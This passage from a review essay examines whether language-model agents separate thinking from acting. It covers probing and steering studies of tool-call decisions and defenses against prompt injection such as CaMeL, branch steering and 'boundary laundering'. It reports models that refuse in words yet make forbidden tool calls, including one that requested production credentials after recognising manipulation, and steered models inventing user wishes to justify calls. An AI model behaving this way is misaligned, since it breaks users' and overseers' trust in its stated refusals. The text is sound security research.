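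*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) also keeps this distinction when it applies metareasoning to agents that operate software through its buttons and menus. It jointly weighs the benefits and drawbacks of model reasoning, tool use and checking results, but it doesn't treat every tool call as a computation, because a single call may both return information and press buttons.

A company that accepts the argument should budget for its agent's thinking as it does for other work, but the argument is no reason to treat ten hours of route planning like ten hours of sending refunds.

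### Is some acting a kind of thinking?

An argument from philosophy starts at the other end, with steps that happen outside the head. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, took their first example from Kirsh and Maglio's work on Tetris. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. When a player turns a shape in imagination to see whether it fits, the turning is part of the player's thinking.
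2. If an implant in the player's brain did the turning, that would be part of the player's thinking too.
3. A button that turns the shape on the screen does the same job as the implant.
4. The button is outside the head, but that can't count against it, because whether thinking stops at the head is the question under discussion.
5. So turning the shape on the screen, when a player does it to see whether it fits, is part of thinking.

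Clark and Chalmers conclude that a process in the world counts as thinking if it would count as thinking in the head. They apply this to a Scrabble player who shuffles tiles to find a word, and write that the shuffling is "not part of action; it is part of thought".

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processes from a more contentious one about beliefs. The claim about beliefs rests on a story about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too.

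1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
2. She counts as having believed it because the information was reliably available to guide what she did.
3. The information in Otto's notebook was just as available to him and guided him in the same way.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

If Otto had written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, he would have gone there, and the only differences inside his body would have been those caused by reading the page.

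The accounts agent's memory file closely resembles Otto's notebook. If one line in it changes, the same network will send an invoice to a different address. If anything in an agent counts as its beliefs, the file plausibly does too, provided the scaffold loads it in every session. Clark and Chalmers require that kind of reliability, and a search engine the agent used once would not provide it. The Tetris argument also supports counting a code interpreter's sums as part of the agent's thinking.

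In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object to the extended-mind view with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a thing can interact closely with a thinker without doing any thinking. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they trace the extended-mind view to two mistakes. One is to confuse being connected to a process with being part of it. The other is to neglect the "mark of the cognitive", which is whatever makes a process thinking. They hold that human thinking happens to take place in the head, not that it must.

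Clark (2006) replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, where he calls their label for the first mistake, the "coupling-constitution fallacy", useful. Defenders of the extended mind can answer that nobody supposes the pencil itself thinks. A single brain cell doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4, yet it is part of a system that does. The question is whether the pencil can be part of such a system while the mathematician is using it. The argument about Otto also depends on what the notebook does for him, as well as on his connection to it, and a pencil in a mathematician's pocket does nothing comparable.

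This reply answers the joke but doesn't meet the demand for a mark of the cognitive. We need some idea of which features of memory matter before we can say that the notebook does the same job. One proposed mark is that brain states have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper has meaning only because people read it. It isn't obvious that a language model's states have meaning in their own right. If they don't, this mark can't separate the network from its tools, because neither would be thinking.

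The objection applies most strongly to tools that do more than supply information. A live payment service may be closely coupled to an agent, responding within milliseconds and affecting everything the agent does next, but paying a customer isn't part of the agent's thinking.

Even where the extended-mind argument succeeds, it shows less than the remark about Scrabble suggests. It is a good reason not to call a step an action merely because it happens outside the network, but not a reason to deny that the step is also an action. The Scrabble player physically moves the tiles, and Kirsh and Maglio were right to go on calling such moves actions. The accounts agent's search may well be part of how it thinks about a customer's credit, but it also sends the customer's name to the search company.

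### Choosing a test

Suppose the furniture company adopts a rule that its agent may think freely but must ask before it acts. Programming this rule requires a way to tell actions from thoughts, which the rule doesn't provide.

If the programmer uses the purpose test, the agent can run any number of searches for customers' names without asking permission. With the place test, it has to ask before writing every memory note, and the manager will soon start approving requests without reading them. The effect test would let a calculation run up a large bill unless the programmer counts money as part of the outside world. The permission test can't help, because it depends on already knowing when the agent has to ask, which is what the programmer is trying to decide.

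Different people in the company have good reasons to prefer different tests, and none of them is mistaken about what thinking is. A privacy officer needs to know what information left the company, so the place test suits that job, and it should cover a second agent on someone else's servers. Whoever maintains the backups needs the effect test. A researcher studying why the agent succeeds or fails at a task will learn more from the purpose test, because counting every search as an interruption to thought would obscure how the agent solves problems. Someone training the agent has to decide what it controls, and a manager who approves its steps needs to know which ones require a signature.

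People can choose how to define thinking and acting, but their choice doesn't change what the agent did. If its search sent a customer's name to the search company on Tuesday, the company received the name whether the search counts as thinking or acting. If the agent added a line to its memory file, the file differs from Monday's backup under any definition, and the bill for the rented computer is still $30.

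Some of the other tests have less definite answers. Whether a step needed permission has no answer until somebody has made a rule. Observers have to infer a step's main purpose, and a step may not have a single main purpose. Whether anyone can undo a change depends on who tries and how soon.

Value functions change with the boundary between agent and environment, so Jiang analysed a standard learning algorithm in a way that doesn't depend on where that boundary lies. The furniture company could similarly write its rule without the words "think" and "act". The rule would require the agent to ask before it sends a customer's name to another company, spends more than $20, starts another agent or changes a file that someone else uses. The programmer can check each condition against a record of what the agent did. The rule wouldn't cover the advice to drop the supplier, because a program can't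 easily recognise advice that a manager is about to follow.

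## Whether the model itself separates thinking from acting

A log of an agent's steps doesn't show how the network produced them. Whatever developers call its output, the network could contain one part that determines what to do and another that does it.

The way developers train models gives little reason to expect a model to separate thinking from acting. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce a model's reasoning, replies and tool calls, so training on one kind of output can change the others. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) encountered this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with 8 billion weights that can run with or without reasoning. They had it follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. This is a choice between acting and holding back, although it isn't a tool call.

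With reasoning off, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, this fell to 23.2%, but the model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Mendi and Bent then trained the model to output only the decision, without reasoning. Its score without reasoning rose from 0.096 to 0.620 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score with reasoning fell from 0.536 to 0.367.

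Thinking and acting may still be separate in a model that uses the same weights for both, because one network can contain specialised parts, just as one brain does. Researchers look for such parts in the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something about the model from its activations, such as whether it will call a tool. They can also use activation steering, which changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector), to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Steering is the better test of what causes a decision, because a probe may pick up information that the model never uses.

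### When the call decision forms

If a model thought first and acted afterwards, its decision to call a tool would form during the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for the decision before the reasoning started. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions, each mixing requests that need a tool with requests that the available tools can't meet.

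They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model calls a tool than to a random one in which it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Before the first token of reasoning, AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of questions. It dipped early, about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The reasoning may have changed the outcome in some of the remaining cases, though errors by the probe would explain others.

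To steer the models, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the activations just before the reasoning and averaged them separately for cases with a tool call (μ₊) and without one (μ₋). The difference gives a vector, which they added to the activations h at one layer:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from calling a tool. At the greatest strength, with reasoning on, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of steering. (The lower end is 7% in the paper's abstract.) A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

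The steered models often produced reasons for the new decision. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered reasoning. On one set of questions, they agreed about 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they found that it had invented facts or user wishes to justify the call.

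The steering results don't show that models decide first and think afterwards, although the paper's title suggests they do. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning, so the vector could have worked by changing the reasoning rather than a decision already made. On the same questions, it added a tool call in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned and 29% when it didn't. That difference would be surprising if the reasoning came too late to affect the decision.

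The probes may also succeed because the prompt alone often makes it predictable that the model won't call a tool. Some prompts list no tools, and others list only unsuitable ones. Ruling out this less interesting explanation would require comparing the probes with a classifier that receives only the text, and the paper has no such comparison.

Mendi and Bent tested a probe on Qwen3-8B before and after the model reasoned about whether to speak. Before the reasoning, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text. After the reasoning, it reached 0.976. The later probe may only detect an answer already present in the reasoning, so Mendi and Bent also altered the reasoning. The model's decisions were closer to those it made with its full reasoning when they kept the first half than when they used meaningless filler, so the content of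 the reasoning had a modest effect.

The same network can also decide immediately. In the version that Mendi and Bent trained to output only a decision, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift for over-calling, which means calling a tool when none of the available ones applies. With reasoning off, a probe could predict over-calling by Qwen3-4B from the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.994. With reasoning on, average precision, which measures how reliably a probe's high scores pick out real cases, was 0.083 before the reasoning and 0.676 at the end. Missed calls, where the model fails to use a tool it needs, could be predicted earlier, with average precision already between 0.81 and 0.93 before the reasoning in the Qwen3 models tested.

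In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. They had the model find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door, interrupted its reasoning at many points, and forced it to choose one of four moves. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. When the model also announced its choice in the reasoning, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

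Differences between the tasks explain these results better than differences between the models, because Esakkiraja and colleagues and Ke and colleagues both tested Qwen3-4B with reasoning on. In every prompt that Ke and colleagues used to study over-calling, no available tool applied, so the probe couldn't succeed by checking for a suitable tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues mixed such prompts with others that plainly needed a call. The two studies also used different measures. Average precision tends to be low when the event is rare, so the figures probably exaggerate the difference between the two studies' results.

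A model's decision seems to form about as early as the prompt allows. If the request and the list of tools already determine what to do, the decision can be present in the network before the model writes a word. The decision forms during the reasoning when the prompt leaves the choice open, as in a conversation that the model might or might not join.

### What the decision consists of

Just before a model calls a tool, its activations can indicate that it doesn't need one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models tasks at three levels of difficulty, such as multiplying ordinary numbers or enormous ones. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether a model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. The probe also worked within each level, so it was doing more than telling hard tasks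 from easy ones.

The models made poor use of this information. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could solve without tools. When Sun and colleagues told models to use tools sparingly, the models skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, offer a possible explanation for the surplus calls. They studied Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, so that any tool call begins with the first token of the response. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed by a single verb. The model opened a tool call when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" one. Not every pair produced this difference, and they kept 500 that did.

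They then copied activations from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, one position and one layer at a time. At layer 24, about two-thirds of the way through the network, copying the activations at the last position of the prompt was enough to make the model open a tool call in every pair they had held back for testing. They averaged the difference at this point over 300 other pairs:

μ_Δ = average of (h_write − h_discuss)

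Adding this one vector to the "discuss" runs raised the share that opened a call from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it from the "write" runs had the opposite effect.

The vector came from coding tasks, but after rescaling, it also controlled calls that searched the web, queried a database or sent an email. It had less effect in long customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, where the model had between 16 and 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. There, subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it induced a call in 70.0% of the turns in which the model would have answered in text. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the effect is real, but other factors also influence the model's decisions in realistic conversations.

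Gong and colleagues found comparable vectors in six other models. The results were weakest in Granite-3.3-8B. When requests implied a need for a tool without using a verb that signaled it, subtracting the vector stopped 35.5% of Granite's tool calls, compared with at least 93% in the other models.

They also removed parts of the prompt to find out what makes Qwen3-8B likely to call a tool. The full prompt contained role instructions, tool descriptions, and a tool-call template. The table gives the average probability that the model opened a call.

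| What the prompt contained | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role instructions and tool descriptions | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Role instructions and format template | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

The model almost never started a tool call without the template, even though the prompt described the tools. Given only the template, it nearly always started one, even though there was no tool to call. The gpt-oss models similarly called undefined tools. The tool descriptions seem mainly to make the model more selective.

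The template creates a strong tendency to call a tool when there is a task. The verb "write" does little to cause a call and leaves this tendency mostly intact, but "discuss" activates features that suppress it. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can isolate and interpret. When Gong and colleagues switched off five of these features, out of more than 650,000, the model opened a tool call on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.

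Under this template, Qwen3-8B tends to call a tool when given a task, and answering in words requires suppressing that tendency. This is almost the reverse of the two-part picture, in which a model thinks by default and needs something extra to act.

The vector at layer 24 controls only whether a call begins. The network still has to choose a tool and fill in the arguments, so the vector is not the acting part of the model. Ke and colleagues found that steering changed how often models called tools but not whether the arguments were correct. Earlier research found a single direction that controls whether chat models refuse a request, even though refusing is purely verbal. Finding a vector that controls a behaviour is therefore not evidence that the behaviour has a separate system.

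The information behind the decision to make a call must also be spread widely through the network, because in the study by Ke and colleagues, probes that used randomly chosen neurons detected mistakes almost as well as probes that used carefully selected ones. The selected neurons mattered only for steering. Ke and colleagues combined the two methods so that steering switched on only when a probe predicted a mistake. Across six models, this cut the over-calling rate from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised the rate of correct calls from 68.9% to 83.1%.

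### When words and calls diverge

Sun and colleagues also asked models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. The two Llama models often wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The opposite failure, in which a model refuses in words but makes the call, matters more for safety.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models refuse a request in text but still make a forbidden tool call. In February 2026 they tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which their developers have since replaced. The models worked in simulated settings from six regulated fields, such as finance and law, and could access sensitive records through mock tools. The researchers varied the scenario, the wording and the standing instructions, and collected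 17,420 usable runs. They counted a run as a gap if the model made a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and contained none of the planted private data.

With neutral instructions, the share of harmful requests that produced a gap ranged from 2% for Claude to 21% for GPT-5.2. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. Instructions that stressed safety helped every model, but 219 gaps remained, and the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

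Claude's better record came largely from using tools less. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs where they did call a tool, all six models performed similarly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

A model that makes a forbidden tool call and then refuses the request is not always contradicting itself. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the refusal in the final message, after the tool calls had finished. A model might have requested the records, recognised from the result how sensitive they were, and then refused to pass them on. That change of mind would be reasonable, although too late to prevent the forbidden call.

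In other cases the model recognised the problem beforehand. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted the unsafe runs with a keyword classifier, which is a rough method. It placed 87% of Claude's unsafe runs in a category where the model acknowledges a risk and then goes ahead. In one example, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it, resolved not to help bypass security, and then requested four sets of production credentials. Its stated reason was that the tools had their own access controls, which could check whether the user had permission.

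Claude was in effect relying on the two-part picture, treating its call as a proposal that something else would check. In that run, a check did block the requests. But across the experiment, the models attempted forbidden calls at about the same rate whether or not a check was in place.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat with tool use more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three, which presented the same harmful or harmless request in a plain chat, with tools, and with tools and added pressure to comply. For each model, they counted how many of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools.

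| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of these, unsafe call with tools | Of these, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A high refusal rate in chat did not predict how a model behaved with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen3-14B's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen3-14B is a much smaller model. Command R7B did best partly because it rarely called tools at all.

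These refusals and calls come from separate runs, so no model contradicted itself within a single response. The prompts also differed. The versions with tools asked for specific tools by name and the chat versions mentioned none, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the presence of tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warned that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent, and these figures support that warning.

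Gupta and colleagues also measured activity along the direction associated with refusal inside the models. With tools in the prompt, this activity fell in four of the five models, and in all five, low activity predicted an unsafe call with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. This suggests that tools weaken a model's tendency to refuse. But restoring the activity to its level in chat eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It eliminated 90% in the fifth, Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the cases where an unsafe call was eliminated, the model called no tool at all, and at least 80% of the calls that remained were unsafe.

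The refusal direction therefore affects whether a model acts more than it affects how safely the model acts. It may also be a poor measure of refusal in some of these models. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful requests in chat, but removing a tendency to refuse should make them refuse fewer.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven open-weight models on harmful requests that came with the address of a relevant web page. The models had one tool, which fetched the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, so the refusal is less likely to be a change of mind prompted by the result. When asked only to summarise the same page, the models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time, so they were responding to what the user wanted and not to the address alone.

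A model can also give a harmful answer without calling a tool. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but in 59.5% of all cases it made no call and gave a harmful answer based on its training. Its overall rate of harmful answers was among the highest of the seven models, though it would have ranked safest if only tool calls had been counted.

Nawal and colleagues then tested whether training a model to refuse in words would also change its tool calls. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The training contained no tool calls. Afterwards, three of the models called the tool for fewer of the harmful requests. The share fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 points in Hermes-3 and 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still called the tool for at least 94.9%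 of the harmless requests.

The training damaged the other four models too much to give a clear result. Two of them stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one called it noticeably less often, and one produced the token for a tool call over and over. This was a pilot with a single training run per model, so another run might give different results. Still, the pilot shows that training a model on what to say can sometimes affect what it does with its tools.

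Steering gave equally mixed results. Nawal and colleagues pushed the models along a direction they had derived from written refusals with no tool present. This reduced harmful tool calls by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B but increased them by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with a random push.

### Two dispositions in one network

None of these studies found separate parts of the network for thinking and acting. A model's own words can directly affect its tool calls. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose a short opening sentence for the model to continue, stating either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move followed the transplanted reasoning. Changing the model's activations had much less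 effect.

Still, if a model can have a disposition to refuse in words without one to withhold a tool call, and vice versa, the two dispositions are different. Training is a likely reason for the gap. Nawal and colleagues point out that safety training mostly supervises text replies, so a model gets less practice at declining to make a call. People have similar gaps. Someone may sincerely turn down a second helping and then pick at the dish while clearing the table, but nobody concludes from this that separate parts of them control what they say and what they do.

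A refusal is a message to the user, and the CoALA framework classifies such messages as external actions, just like tool calls. A mismatch between a model's refusals and its tool calls is therefore a mismatch between two kinds of action, not between thinking and acting. When a model refuses in words but still makes the call, both conflicting outputs come from the same network, often after the same reasoning.

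A model comes closest to a real split between thinking and acting when it reaches the right conclusion and acts against it, as Claude did with the credentials. Okcu and colleagues describe three small examples from their grid in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. Evidently, a conclusion in the reasoning can fail to control the next action, but this looks more like a failure within one process than a failure of communication between two.

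Most of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from small open-weight ones. The largest model in these probing and steering experiments has 70 billion weights, and most have fewer than 15 billion. Gong and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B only with reasoning off, so their vector may matter less when a model reasons first. Frontier models have had much more training in tool use, which could have made their calls match their words more closely or less. Cartagena and Teixeira could study only the output of those models, because probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which companies that keep their weights private don't normally give to outsiders.

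## Systems designed to separate reasoning from execution

A model that refuses a request in words may still make the forbidden tool call, so developers can't rely on its stated conclusions to control what it does. Several groups have instead built a separation into the software around the model. They often describe this as separating reasoning from execution, but depending on the system, what they separate may be processes, permissions, information or, less often, intelligence.

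### Privilege separation

The idea comes from operating systems. Ordinary programs can't directly access the kernel, the core of the system that controls the hardware, so an attacker who takes over one program doesn't automatically control the machine.

Fokou traces the version most relevant to agents back to Provos, Friedl and Honeyman's work on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. They split the program into two processes. One handles network traffic, where attacks are most likely, and has few privileges. The other, called the monitor, controls authentication. The two communicate only through a defined channel. An attacker who takes over the network-facing process still lacks the monitor's privileges.

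This protection does not depend on the compromised component's goals. That is a large part of its appeal for language models, because people can limit what a model can access without first settling what its goals are or whether it has any.

The main threat in this literature is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text a model will read, such as an email or a web page. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, notes that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one category of text while safely processing another. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If the model that reads an email has no permission to send anything, an attacker gains much less by persuading it.

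In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They accept that an agent built this way can't do arbitrary tasks, and doubt that general-purpose agents based on current kinds of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees.

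That concession points to a weakness in the comparison with OpenSSH. The monitor has a narrow job, so its designers could list in advance which requests it should accept. People want agents because they can do many different things, and each one adds a request that the privileged side has to accept or refuse.

### Fixing the plan in advance

In a plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model plans to read today's calendar and then send an email to John Doe's address. Instructions planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but they can still change what the email says.

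The second stage can involve thinking, although the word "execute" suggests otherwise. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, calls the planner the agent's "strategic mind" and the executor its "tactical workhorse". The executor it describes can be plain code, a smaller language model or a complete ReAct agent, which reasons and chooses its own tool calls. When the executor is a ReAct agent, the design separates strategy from tactics, and both the planner and the executor reason.

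A stricter design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action selector, confines the model to choosing actions. A customer-service model might turn each request into one of three fixed actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order, and never see the result. The result therefore can't mislead the model, but the model also can't do anything that depends on it, which rules out most of what people use agents for.

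### CaMeL

In 2023, Willison proposed a less restrictive arrangement with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary. It can use that name to tell the software to display the summary without reading it.

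Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document there. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and malicious text in the notes may lead it to return someone else's. The document would then go to the wrong person even though the plan hadn't changed.

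Their own system, CaMeL (2025), is meant to close the gap. Its privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python, based only on the user's request. If the user wants to remind Bob of a meeting and Bob's address is in the latest email, the program might look like this:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
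```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Because `address` comes from `message`, it is tagged as coming from an untrusted source. Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the policy allows email only to a trusted recipient, and the system can prompt the user about any other address.

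CaMeL mainly separates information, by ensuring that no single model both chooses the actions and reads what strangers have written. The privileged model controls the tools without seeing the email's text. The interpreter carries out the actions, but the reasoning is not confined to the privileged model, because the quarantined model also needs some to find an address in a rambling email, and it has no tools.

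Fokou objects that the privileged model in such designs can still both reason and execute. This seems too strong for CaMeL, whose interpreter runs the program and can stop any call. A fairer claim would be that the privileged model determines which actions are possible, and that CaMeL relies on it to do this well.

### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original evaluation, stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data for everyday office and travel tasks.

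Later measurements confirm CaMeL's security but show a greater loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports similar figures on a broader set of tasks, where CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and retained 31.0% of useful work. Both papers propose rival systems, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL, so CaMeL might have done better with a more careful set-up.

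These systems lose some of their utility because they have to plan before seeing any tool results. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL retained no utility on three agents, for GitHub, shopping and daily life, because its planner couldn't turn the tasks into a complete program beforehand. A planner also has to write code to process results it hasn't seen, which it can't do unless the tool descriptions specify the exact format of each result. The standard descriptions in AgentDojo don't specify these formats.

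CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when it has to enforce policies. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested it with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 tasks for the messaging service Slack. It completed 13 to 17 of them without policies and only 4 to 6 with them. Willison worries that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who receive constant requests for approval eventually say yes to everything.

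Better models lose less performance when they have to plan without seeing the data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of professional tasks that require several agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

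The hardest case is an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A click at a given point might log in or delete a file, depending on what is displayed there, but a CaMeL planner isn't allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for whatever might appear. At each branch point, a quarantined model examines the screen and answers a fixed question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

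These programs average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, even though its planner never sees the screen.

CaMeL guarantees what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, which means that execution stays within a plan based only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of that plan runs, so every branch gives an attacker an opening. Foerster and colleagues call the deliberate misuse of this influence "branch steering". The agent still takes only steps that the planner wrote, but it takes them in circumstances the planner did not write them for.

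### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its guarantee no longer holds when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a parent agent calls other agents as tools. Suppose the parent fetches some text from a database and passes a summary to a second agent, with a request to send it to a colleague. The parent's interpreter has labelled the text as untrusted, but the second agent receives it in a message from the parent, which it treats as its user. The second agent's privileged model therefore reads the text as part of a trusted request.

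They call this boundary laundering and prove that it is a general problem. The proof assumes that agents can pass on their tools' results and base later requests on them. It starts with any system of two or more agents in which one agent has a tool that returns untrusted results.

1. If A has a child agent, some request will lead A to use the tool and then give the child an instruction that depends on the result.
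2. If A has a parent instead, the parent can call A, receive the tool's result, and call A again with an instruction that depends on it.
3. In both cases, some agent makes its plan on the basis of untrusted data.
4. So the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property.

The same text can be data to one agent and an instruction to the next, and nothing in the text determines which. Similarly, one program may run a command that deletes a file, while another only displays the command on the screen.

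The remedy is to give agents two channels, one for a parent agent's instructions and one for any values it passes on that came from tools. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on a tool result. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two channels. GPT-5.5 lowered the first average because it resisted every attack even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than the model.

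### Effects as types

ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, avoids separating the planner from the data. The model writes programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies what effects it can have as well as what kind of value it returns.

Their simplest example is a calculator for public use. The developer declares that the program the model writes must have type integer. If a malicious user asks the model to delete all the server's files before doing the sum, the model may write a program that does so. But any program that touches files has a different type, so the type checker rejects it before it runs.

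In programs like these, the line between calculating and acting is explicit. The earlier refund program did not show whether `refund` would pay anyone. In ELBA, the type of a function that made payments would have to show that it does more than return a value.

Developers can also define their own effects. For example, an agent that compiles bibliographies might be allowed to write only entries it has fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, to a file. The agent can freely sort and filter these entries, but it can't write one it made up, because only the function that queries DBLP can produce a value of the type that the writing function accepts.

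Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets a model read untrusted data and then call tools, though what the model has read may restrict which calls it can make. Zhou and colleagues tested this with simulated attacks in which every compromised sub-agent obeyed the attacker. ELBA resisted all 735 attacks for each of four models when its policies were in force, while up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without them. The policies also blocked legitimate work, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 tasks under attack, down from 523.

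ELBA separates permissions, but the same model reasons about the data and writes the program.

### Symbolic checkers

*VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the work more sharply between a language model, which proposes each action, and a symbolic checker, a program that verifies the action against explicit rules. The rules cover medication limits, financial thresholds and the required order of steps, among other things.

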